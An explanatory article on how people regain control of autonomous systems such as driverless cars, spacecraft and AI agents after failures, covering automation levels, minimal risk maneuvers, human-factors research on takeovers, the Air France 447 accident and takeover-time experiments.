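# How people regain control of fully autonomous systems after a malfunction

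## What does it mean to regain control of a fully autonomous system?

A fully autonomous system performs its whole task, including responding to its own failures, without a person supervising or standing by. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example. Spacecraft far from Earth, some drones and weapons, trading programs and AI agents also work this way for some or all of the time they run. Any of these systems can break down or encounter a situation its designers didn't plan for, and people must then regain control. This means finding out what happened, bringing the system to an acceptable state, and either letting it resume its task or taking it out of service.

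Most of the vocabulary for regaining control of an autonomous system comes from road vehicles, because engineers and regulators in that field have had to write down who must do what when the automation fails.

### Who handles the failure

A car that steers itself is not autonomous for that reason alone. Plenty of cars hold their lane and their distance while a driver watches, and if a camera dies the driver has to steer. A more useful test is who performs the *fallback*: whatever takes over the task, or ends it, when the system can no longer perform it normally. SAE International, a society of engineers, and ISO, the international standards body, apply this test in their *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which sets out the familiar levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Above Level 0 the duties fall like this:

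| Level | Who drives | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The system does part; a person does the rest and supervises | The person, at once |
| 3 | The system, within its operational design domain | A person, after a takeover request |
| 4 | The system, within its operational design domain | The system |
| 5 | The system, with no such limit | The system |

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speed, time of day) the designers built the system to handle. A *takeover request* is the system's signal that a person must resume control.

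Driving and fallback are separate abilities. A Level 3 system can do all the driving in a motorway traffic jam and still have no reliable way to cope with a failed radar. A qualified person must therefore sit at the wheel, free to look away from the road but ready to respond. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody has that duty, and SAE and ISO allow a manufacturer to prevent occupants from performing the fallback where this reduces the risk of a crash. The level describes the system's design, so a Level 2 system remains Level 2 even if its driver falls asleep.

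Regulators now make the same distinction. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global regulation for driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the vendor AUTOCRYPT, describes the regulation's basic division as between features that need a fallback user and features that do not.

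### In, on and out of the loop

A person with a duty to respond can do little if they don't know what is going on. Human-factors researchers call such a person "out of the loop", but for years they used the phrase to mean different things. A working group from universities, research institutes and carmakers proposed a common definition in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018), based on whether the person physically controls the vehicle and whether they monitor the driving situation. Someone who does both is *in the loop*, someone who only monitors is *on the loop*, and someone who does not monitor is *out of the loop*, even if they have both hands on the wheel.

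Monitoring, as they use the word, requires *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. They also treat the three positions as ranges on a continuum, because a driver can control only part of the task or only partly monitor it.

At the higher levels of automation, designers deliberately put the driver out of the loop. Merat and colleagues left open whether a driver can then get back in safely without first spending some time on the loop, and research on why people take over badly is largely about that transition. Their work covers only systems whose makers expect some human control or supervision, which is sensible for a study of drivers. But it leaves out the *remote operator*, who helps the vehicle from elsewhere and matters most once a driverless car has stopped. The remote operator may have been attending to a different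 car when the alert came in. By the same definitions, this person starts out of the loop, and lacks the sense of motion and the memory of the last few hundred metres that even a distracted driver has.

### Three triggers

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to break off a trip, and sorted them into three groups that also fit other machines fairly well. The first is essentially internal faults, such as a dead sensor, a software error or a loss of power. The second is leaving the operational design domain, where the equipment works but the car was not designed for the current road or weather. The third covers events the designers did not foresee, foresaw but left out, or expected in a milder form, as well as misbehavior by passengers.

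These categories are not clearly separated. Kröger and Brettin count local fog and flash ice as faults, although another engineer might say the system had left its domain. ISO's *Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) excludes failure detection from its scope, on the grounds that the cases are numerous and the industry has no agreed way to classify them.

Still, the distinction between triggers matters because it affects whether anyone notices the problem. Self-checks catch many faults, and a map or rain sensor can show that the system is near the limit of its operating conditions, but an unforeseen situation may set off no alarm. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) points out that designers cannot determine in advance everything a deep learning model may output, so systems that run on one can always have states that nobody has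 identified. The trigger also limits what a person can do afterwards. A car that stopped for rain may be fit to drive on once the rain ends, but one that stopped because of a broken radar still has the fault.

### Why a minimal risk condition need not be safe

After a failure, a driverless car that cannot carry on performs a *minimal risk maneuver*, in which it brings itself to a stop or another low-risk state. ISO specifies that the car should stop in the safest way it can, which is often not the quickest, and permits it to break traffic rules to do so, for instance by halting in its lane. Once the maneuver starts, the system cannot return to normal driving automatically, and Kröger and Brettin report that the ISO standard always requires human interaction before the car resumes its trip. European Union rules are looser and let the system confirm through a self-check that the cause is gone.

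The maneuver ends in a *minimal risk condition*, the state with the lowest risk attainable at that moment. That risk can still be high. Stopping in a live motorway lane may be a malfunctioning car's best remaining option and still be unacceptably dangerous, and a fairly safe stop on the shoulder can become dangerous as traffic changes. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes this condition from a "safe state", a term it reserves for a state that poses no unreasonable risk.

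The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith developed this point in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022). If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, or a blizzard closes the road ahead, stopping in the lane is the best any driver could do. But if a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, the system cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may again be the best the system can do, even though the car was still physically able to reach the shoulder. Smith would call the lane stop the *attainable* minimal risk condition and the shoulder stop the *expected* one, and would count the difference as a failure of the automated system.

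Smith's reason is as much logical as practical. If the minimal risk condition is whatever a system can attain, every system that manages to stop attains it. Any car that stops in its lane when the driver ignores a takeover request would then qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist. The SAE and ISO text does not fully avoid this problem. In one note, a stop in the current path of travel counts as a minimal risk condition at Level 4. Another note gives the example of a Level 3 system that can reach the condition only when the shoulder is empty, which makes sense only if stopping in the lane is not enough. Smith's distinction resolves this inconsistency, but it requires defining where the automated system ends and the rest of the car begins, which he admits is tricky.

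### Degrees of regained control

ISO/IEC describe what a person regains in terms that apply to any automated AI system. A *controller*, who may be a human or another external agent, acts through *control points*, such as a physical switch, a software function or a signal receiver. In a *transfer of control*, one controller releases a set of these points and another takes them over. The transfer may include a confirmation. Taking over control points is different from using them, so a remote operator can have control of the brakes for an hour without braking.

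A system is controllable if it presents its state well enough for the controller to act on it, and if it accepts and executes instructions that change that state. ISO/IEC use the term *out of control state* only for an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, and they list communication failure among the causes. A system can misbehave without being out of control. For example, a credit program that wrongly blocks a loan has failed at its job but is still safe. A system can also be in an unsafe state while doing exactly what its specification requires.

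There are several steps between no control and full control. ISO (2025) separates remote support of low-speed automated vehicles into monitoring, assistance and driving. The following steps are somewhat finer and are ordered by how much of the task the person takes on.

At the least, a person receives only information. The system transmits its position and its fault, and the person cannot change anything through it, though calling the police may help considerably. With *advising*, a remote operator suggests a path or answers a question about a blocked road while the vehicle still drives itself. This is remote assistance, from which BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Koopman observes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the computer stays in charge of driving and, by implication, of safety. Under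 the German rules that Kröger and Brettin describe, the car carries out an operator's alternative maneuver only if the automated system accepts it.

*Approving* gives the person a veto. The system proposes a way back into traffic, and the car stays where it is until the operator accepts the proposal or picks another from a list. *Stopping* is a form of override in which the person ends what the system is doing, whether or not it has signalled for help. This takes one command and little understanding of the scene. Stopping still carries risk, because the command also determines where the machine comes to rest, and ISO/IEC warn that people cannot always reverse the side effects of a change of state.

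*Taking over the controls* means steering, braking and accelerating, either from the driver's seat or remotely. It gives a person the most authority over a moving vehicle and demands the most situation awareness. Under the European Union's definition, quoted by the French transport ministry's DGITM (2024), a remote intervention operator may not drive the vehicle. *Fetching the machine by hand* is the last option when no remote control point works. Somebody travels to the machine and drives it, tows it or switches it off.

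### One failed sensor in four cars

Take a car at 50 km/h, covering about 14 metres every second, and let one of its forward sensors fail.

In a supervised car, the driver is the first to act after a malfunction. SAE and ISO describe a steering feature whose camera can no longer detect lane markings reliably. The car displays a malfunction message and the feature switches itself off at the same time, so the driver must steer immediately. A driver who was supervising the car, as the role requires, already knows what is happening on the road. If the fault produces no message, the driver must also notice it.

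When a driver is on call, the system acts first, mainly to give the driver time to take over. It issues a takeover request and keeps driving for several seconds while it slows down. The driver then either continues by hand or stops the car in a sensible place. If the driver never responds, the car may stop in its lane. BMW Group sold such a feature for speeds up to 60 km/h and told drivers to be ready within a few seconds. Mercedes-Benz allowed ten seconds, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). At a steady 50 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres in that time. Mercedes paused its system in January 2026, and electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW planned to drop its own that April, apparently because the technology was expensive and drivers could use it in so few situations.

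A driverless car with remote help handles the first half minute after a sensor fails on its own. It switches on the hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for assistance. If the remaining sensors cannot establish that the way to the shoulder is clear, it stops in the lane. None of these steps depends on human reaction time. Once the car has stopped, the remote operator finds out what failed, looks at the surroundings, speaks to any passengers, and decides whether the car should stay put, creep to a better spot or rejoin traffic. Since the sensor is still broken, the car usually can't rejoin traffic unless other sensors can fully cover for it. Creeping to a better spot is also risky. Kröger and Brettin note that the operator's connection may drop partway, or that the faulty car may swerve into the next lane and end up in a worse position than before.

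Without a network link, the driverless car should behave the same way until it stops, provided its designers did not make the maneuver depend on the network. Once it has stopped, its call for assistance reaches nobody. The operator knows at most that the car has stopped transmitting and where it last reported its position, and cannot advise it, approve its actions or order it to move. If the car is standing in a live lane, it fits the ISO/IEC description of an out of control state for anyone at a distance, even though it is stationary and its brakes worked as intended. A passenger, police officer or recovery crew has to deal with it on the spot, and the crew may have to get through the traffic jam it is causing.

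## Why do people struggle to take over when automation fails?

Drivers who supervise a car's automation often don't know what is happening on the road when they have to take back the steering, though they should. Researchers saw the same problem in aviation long before cars could steer themselves. Merat and colleagues trace it to studies from the 1970s and 1980s, in which pilots who had been out of the control loop were slower to notice a change in how the aircraft handled, and recovered less well, than pilots who had been flying by hand. Automation tends to make people pay less attention and get less practice, and both make it harder to take over.

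### What the designer leaves over

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist who studied process plants. Designers who see human operators as unreliable and best removed automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. That includes the hardest cases, the abnormal conditions that nobody could specify well enough to program. Operators also lose the practice they need for these cases, because they no longer do the routine work that taught them to handle the plant.

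Manual control skills, particularly fine timing, fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring a plant may control it like a beginner. When moving a plant to a new setting by hand, a practiced operator makes very few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. If the readings start to oscillate, an operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last correction was too strong. People also need more skill than usual when they take over, because they mostly do so when something has gone wrong.

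People also struggle to recall what they learned in a classroom and never used. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, regular simulator practice, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to supply intelligence. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never intervene.

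### How a supervisor falls behind

Even a well-practiced operator needs to know the current state of the system, and that knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. By the time they took over, they had in mind mostly predictions and half-made decisions rather than a list of readings. A person who has to act within seconds has none of this. Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, distinguishes between detecting that a system has failed and understanding the state it is in. An alarm can alert the operator to a failure, but it helps much less with understanding the system's state.

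People can't watch a system continuously, so their knowledge of its current state can become outdated. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

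People may become complacent even when they aren't tired, because someone who has seen a machine get things right for months has good reason to check it less. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported an experiment in which people monitored flight instruments, some with a computer aid that prompted them to act. When the aid failed to prompt them about an event that the gauges clearly showed, its users responded wrongly about 41% of the time. People without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a false prompt that the instruments contradicted, its users responded wrongly 65% of the time.

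Sometimes people lack the information they need to notice a fault. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that the readings stay normal until it can't compensate any further. By then, the person has to take over a system that is already in serious trouble. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, because gradual decline, which may be a virtue in a human worker, makes a machine's failure harder to spot.

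In *mode confusion*, the automation is working but the person is wrong about which of its settings is active, so they can't know that it is time to intervene. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, gives the example of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. The pilots probably did not realize that their Boeing 747 had stayed in "heading mode" and never switched to "navigation mode". Endsley lists a possible case from 1992, when an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. Barshi, who works at NASA and is a qualified airline pilot, wants systems to show when they are about to change state and when the conditions for an expected change are missing.

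People also struggle because their workload rises suddenly when automation fails. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) describes a jump from mental underload, while the automation is coping, to overload, when the person has to solve a problem that the automation caused or could not handle. The person must work out what failed while also controlling the machine. A driver may have only a few seconds to do both before the car reaches an obstacle.

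People who supervise AI agents face a version of the monitoring problem that Bainbridge thought had no solution. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the computer has the job because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should settle which decisions to accept. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her paper to office work in which AI agents perform the tasks and a human steps in if something goes wrong. The parallel is persuasive, but the post does not test how well such supervisors do.

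### Does more automation make failures worse?

If these mechanisms are real, people should do worse after a failure when the automation had been doing more for them. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 by having participants make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. They varied how much of the deciding the system did before it failed. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide on their own. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers. Intermediate levels of automation seemed to preserve more awareness.

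Endsley and David Kaber followed this up in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), with thirty participants and a wider range of automation levels. This time, participants' awareness tended to rise with automation, and so did the workload they reported. Overall, their performance after a failure was almost unrelated to the level of automation.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch led a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. She and her co-authors ranked a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage, or if it reached a later stage in the sequence from gathering information through analyzing it and choosing an action to carrying it out. They then measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking of results, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical):

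| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The researchers call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. But results varied widely between the studies behind the averages. Of the 11 studies that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

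The trade-off looked sharpest where automation went from analyzing the situation to choosing the action. Across the studies that included this change, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This would explain much of why people struggle to take over, since a person who still chooses the actions has to keep thinking about the situation. But the figure appears to come from only two experiments, because the other studies in that group did not measure performance after a breakdown.

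Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, and critics asked whether the result would hold for professionals doing real work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. A valve stuck open during a routine test of the pressure relief system, and the same fault recurred later, after another disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown. The crews were supposed to close a second valve to stop the loss of coolant. More automation did not make them measurably worse at this, and their situation awareness improved.

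Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that the valve had failed while the computer support kept working. A tool that helps people manage faults might help more when it does more, but that is little evidence of what happens when the tool stops working. They also objected that the awareness measure asked operators how important various plant readings had been, since an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews per condition and no measure of routine performance for comparison. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, which Wickens and colleagues thought deserved more weight.

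Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). To address sample size, they added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. The disagreement went beyond statistics, because they had argued earlier that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody should expect to deduce how people will perform in a control room from how they perform in a laboratory game.

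The objection about the valve matters most for regaining control. The nuclear study gives reason to doubt that automation always dulls a trained crew that is still working through procedures with it, but it doesn't show how the same crew would cope if the automation failed without warning. For an ordinary driver who has been reading email, the student experiments may be the closer comparison. The evidence from cars is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because some studies had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving.

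### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders from the Atlantic two years later and published its final report in 2012. The report describes professional pilots taking over from automation that had disconnected without warning, a case the nuclear study did not cover.

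At about 02:02 UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest. Two co-pilots remained, with the aircraft cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet near storms.

At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers could no longer reconcile the readings. One co-pilot announced that he had the controls. The aircraft was flyable and its engines were working normally, but its speed displays were unreliable and it was operating under different control rules. The computers normally prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose much of their lift, but the fault had switched that protection off.

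The aircraft was rolling to the right. As the pilot corrected the roll, he also pulled the nose up much more than he should have at that altitude. A stall warning sounded briefly. Within about ten seconds the other co-pilot had said that they had lost the speed readings and that the control rules had changed, so the crew had perceived the two most important facts. But they did not start the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which uses known combinations of pitch and thrust to keep the aircraft flying safely while the displays are wrong. The aircraft climbed, at one point at 7,000 feet per minute, and rocked from side to side as the pilot tried to level the wings. Bainbridge had described much the same overcorrection in plant operators who were out of practice.

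The speed display on the left side recovered after about half a minute. By then the aircraft was near 37,500 feet and had lost much of its speed in the climb. At 02:10:50 the second co-pilot began calling the captain back. A second later the stall warning started again, this time sounding continuously for 54 seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick.

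The captain returned at about 02:11:42, just over a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. At almost the same moment, the stall warning stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose somewhat, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the correct action appeared to set off the alarm. The captain had missed the start of the emergency and had to work out from the instruments what had happened. According to the BEA, none of the three identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, killing everyone on board.

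Several of the mechanisms described above appear in those four and a half minutes. The co-pilots noticed the failure but didn't understand the state it left them in, and their workload went from light to very heavy within seconds. The BEA also found that neither co-pilot had been trained in manual handling at high altitude or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure there, so they had barely had the chance to acquire these skills, let alone lose them. But one accident can't show how much automation contributed to the outcome. Night, turbulence, a misleading alarm and the lack of a clear division of tasks after the captain left also played a part. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely.

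### When nobody was supervising

The Air France pilots were at least in their seats, facing the instruments, and knew roughly where they were and what the weather was doing. The person who must recover a fully autonomous system may have none of that. They may never have been following the situation, so a handover briefing from the machine has to start from nothing. There may also be no warning if the system hasn't detected its own failure. Bainbridge's point about controllers that hide a developing fault is more serious here because no one is nearby to notice an odd noise or a slow drift, and the first sign may be a stopped car or a complaint from a stranger.

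The controls may be missing as well. A passenger in a driverless taxi with no pedals cannot take over however alert they are.

Some of the difficulties do get smaller, though. People who don't have to monitor the automation can't become complacent about monitoring it. Lu and colleagues cite an argument that the most hazardous designs are intermediate ones, where the automation does nearly everything but a person must still watch it, and that the highest levels of automation may therefore be safer. Skill could improve too. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice during normal work. By that logic, someone who helps stuck vehicles all day may be better prepared than a driver whose car fails once in several years.

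Takeovers differ most in how much time people have. Merat and colleagues describe driving as three nested loops: moment-to-moment steering and braking, maneuvers that take seconds to minutes, and navigation over minutes to hours. A driver who takes over while the car is moving has to enter all three at once. If the vehicle has already stopped itself, nobody has to steer or brake right away, and whoever arrives can study the scene before acting. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they had time, but were much less effective under pressure. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. A car can usually stop and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight has to be kept flying while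 somebody works out what is wrong.

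## How long does a takeover take, and how well does it go?

Most drivers in experiments respond at the controls within a few seconds of a takeover request. The best-known average, 2.72 seconds, comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) quote these figures in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles about Level 3 cars, which need a driver ready to take over.

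At 68 mph, just under the British motorway limit, a car covers about 83 metres in 2.72 seconds and 304 metres in 10 seconds, so the system has to detect the problem that far ahead. It may be able to do this for roadworks marked on its map, but a sudden radar failure gives no warning.

### What the clock measures

Takeover time runs from the request to the person's first control action, but researchers define that action differently. Some count the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel, or when the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues count only a deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They prefer this definition because getting hands and feet into position takes nearly the same time from one situation to the next, and may be largely reflex.

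Even a deliberate input is weak evidence that the driver understands the situation. A driver can brake because an alarm is sounding without knowing whether a lorry is close behind. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) cites two studies that suggest how much longer understanding takes. In 2017 Lu, Coster and de Winter found that people needed between 7 and 20 seconds to gain a basic awareness of what was around the car. A 2014 study led by Merat found that drivers needed around 40 seconds to stabilize their control after a period of automation. A car at 68 mph travels about 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds, and for most of that distance the driver would already count as having taken over.

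The quality of a takeover is harder to measure than its speed. Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators in use and no agreed standard. One common indicator is the minimum time to collision, meaning how many seconds the car was from hitting something at the closest point. A driver can get a good score by braking hard, which is unpleasant for the people in the car and possibly dangerous for those behind it. Two teams using different indicators can therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar takeovers.

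### What lengthens or shortens a takeover

Liang and colleagues count 23 factors that affect takeover time. Some make the task harder, and others make the driver less able to do it. Traffic is one of the clearer factors. In a 2016 experiment led by Körber, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Holding a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any level of traffic. Older drivers were about as quick as younger ones, but a 2018 study led by Li found that after reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61. The form of the takeover request also makes some difference. In a 2019 study led by Yoon, drivers who had been watching a video responded in 2.42 seconds to a purely visual request and in 1.95 seconds when the request included sound and vibration.

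Drivers also take longer to regain control when they have more time to do so. In a 2023 study by a team led by Shahini, the mean takeover time rose from 2.05 to 2.60 seconds when the time budget increased from 5 to 10 seconds. Zhang and colleagues saw the same tendency across the literature, and found that the slower takeovers under longer budgets were generally better. With very little time, drivers tend to overreact. Takeover time therefore depends partly on the deadline, and a very short takeover time may be a sign of alarm.

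Takeover times look shorter in real cars. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. These data are poor evidence that ordinary drivers react faster on real roads, because people who test automated cars for a manufacturer are usually paid to watch the road and so are already on the loop when the request arrives.

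Most people typically take over quickly, but a few take several times as long, so these averages don't describe the slowest drivers. If a designer sets the time budget just above the average, those drivers won't have enough time.

### How much time should the system give?

Researchers usually fix the time budget before the experiment begins. They often give distracted drivers 7 seconds, though Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with that budget still had low situation awareness. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compare, recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Part of the disagreement is about what the extra time is for. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. When Yin and Pan asked elderly people how the takeover felt, the participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable budget also depends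 on speed. Tanshi and Söffker considered 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

Too much time can do harm, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore expect results to improve as the budget grows, level off, and then slowly get worse. They propose that the car should work out a budget for each takeover:

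*time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer*

The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over in the current traffic, using sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, a camera that tracks the driver's gaze, and data about the road. It would then add a buffer to allow for a wrong prediction and to give the driver time to act effectively after first touching the controls. If the car predicts 3 seconds and adds a 6-second buffer, at 68 mph it must issue the takeover request about 274 metres before the point where it can no longer drive.

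Liang and colleagues subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended time budget in each of ten studies and got an average buffer of about 6 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. But in eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the average partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test. In a 2021 experiment, Li and colleagues compared buffers of 3 to 6 seconds directly and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

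The proposal is sensible for problems that a car can predict, such as the end of a mapped motorway. So far, though, the rise and fall in results is a hypothesis that Liang and colleagues want others to test. Adapting the time budget also helps only if the car can control when it requests a takeover. If a fault disables the automation immediately, the car can't give a slow driver more time.

### From a film or a game back to driving

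The Department for Transport commissioned an experiment on what people might do in a self-driving car. Britain's proposed legal scheme calls the person on call in such a car the "user-in-charge". The research agency Lacuna, working with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, recruited 97 people for two driving simulators. It analyzed results from 87 (63 at UCL and 24 at Loughborough) after excluding people who felt simulator sickness, did not follow instructions or had missing data.

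Each participant experienced eight automated motorway drives lasting two to four minutes. In the roadworks scenario, the car travelled at 68 mph in light traffic and issued a takeover request about 100 metres before a roadworks sign. The participant was supposed to notice the new speed limit and slow down. In the congestion scenario, the car travelled at 37 mph in dense traffic until the road cleared, and the participant was supposed to speed up with the other traffic.

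Participants spent two of the drives doing nothing. In the others they watched a film on a phone mounted on the dashboard, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, solved a word search or sudoku, drank water, or pretended to eat popcorn by moving cotton balls into a cup on their chest. The researchers told them to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so". They gave participants up to 30 seconds and didn't mention the 10 seconds that the rules for automated lane keeping allow. At UCL, participants took control by steering or using a pedal. At Loughborough, they said "Ready to drive" and a researcher pressed a button.

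| Activity before the request | Mean takeover time, UCL | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Fully stopped the activity, UCL | Fully stopped the activity, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris on a handheld phone | 4.58 s | 5.25 s | 12.1% | 82.6% |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.43 s | 4.67 s | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Magazine | 4.33 s | 4.50 s | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| Film on a mounted phone | 4.28 s | 4.57 s | 15.5% | 43.5% |
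| Pretend popcorn | 4.02 s | 4.59 s | 81.4% | 79.2% |
| Drinking water | 3.11 s | 3.87 s | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| Nothing (roadworks) | 3.12 s | 3.58 s | – | – |
| Nothing (congestion) | 3.08 s | 3.24 s | – | – |

These averages are all well under 10 seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. The slowest person had been reading a magazine. A car at 68 mph travels about 740 metres in 24.4 seconds. A few people took as long as 15 seconds even when they had been doing nothing. They may have been studying the road before they accepted control, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Others were delayed by trivial tasks, such as putting the lid back on a pen.

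Tetris players were on average the slowest group to take over at both sites, although the department's summary describes phone users as quick because many didn't stop what they were doing. The claim that they carried on has better support. At UCL, only about one in eight Tetris players and one in six film watchers fully stopped before driving. Many of the other Tetris players had put the phone on the passenger seat but couldn't turn the game off, so the music kept playing and they kept glancing back at the phone. At Loughborough, most Tetris players did stop, so the finding about handheld phones rests on one site. Film watchers often left the film running at both sites.

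Once they were driving, participants looked mostly at the road ahead. From the takeover request until they had driven manually for 30 seconds, they spent an average of about a quarter of a second looking at the rear-view mirror and a third of a second at the right-hand one. Five never looked in a mirror on any drive. Participants also glanced at the car's display, which showed only an instruction to take control. The researchers suggest using the display to explain why the car needs help.

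There were some signs that using a phone affected the driving itself. In the congestion scenario, people who had been using one took significantly longer to reach the speed of the surrounding traffic than people who had been doing nothing. The roadworks results are less useful. Participants at UCL took 14 to 19 seconds to slow to the target speed, compared with roughly 3 to 5 seconds at Loughborough. But UCL participants who had been doing nothing took 18.9 seconds, longer than after any activity except Tetris, so the activities can't explain much of the delay. Some people at UCL complained about the feel of the steering, and many strayed from their lane whatever they had been doing beforehand. The researchers had no recording of each person's ordinary driving for comparison, so it is hard to know how much the automation contributed to the straying or the neglected mirrors.

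The participants also had a much easier job than a driver facing a rare failure. They knew that each short drive would end in a request, and after a few drives they knew roughly what it would be about. Real drivers might hear a request after an hour of reading, months after the last one. Nobody in the simulator could get hurt. Both scenarios were planned handovers, with the automation working and a clear alert, so the results don't cover faults that the car fails to detect. The researchers also excluded people who wore glasses, had a speeding fine, or had any of various medical conditions. Someone who has to swap reading glasses for distance glasses might need several more seconds.

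The experiment was large enough to show that phones are worse than magazines, but too small to establish that a 10-second budget is safe for millions of drivers. With 87 people and eight drives each, there were at most 696 takeovers to analyze. Even if every driver had responded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 230, by a standard statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. The real uncertainty would be greater, because the rule assumes independent trials and the slow responses tended to come from the same people.

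### Starting from a video feed

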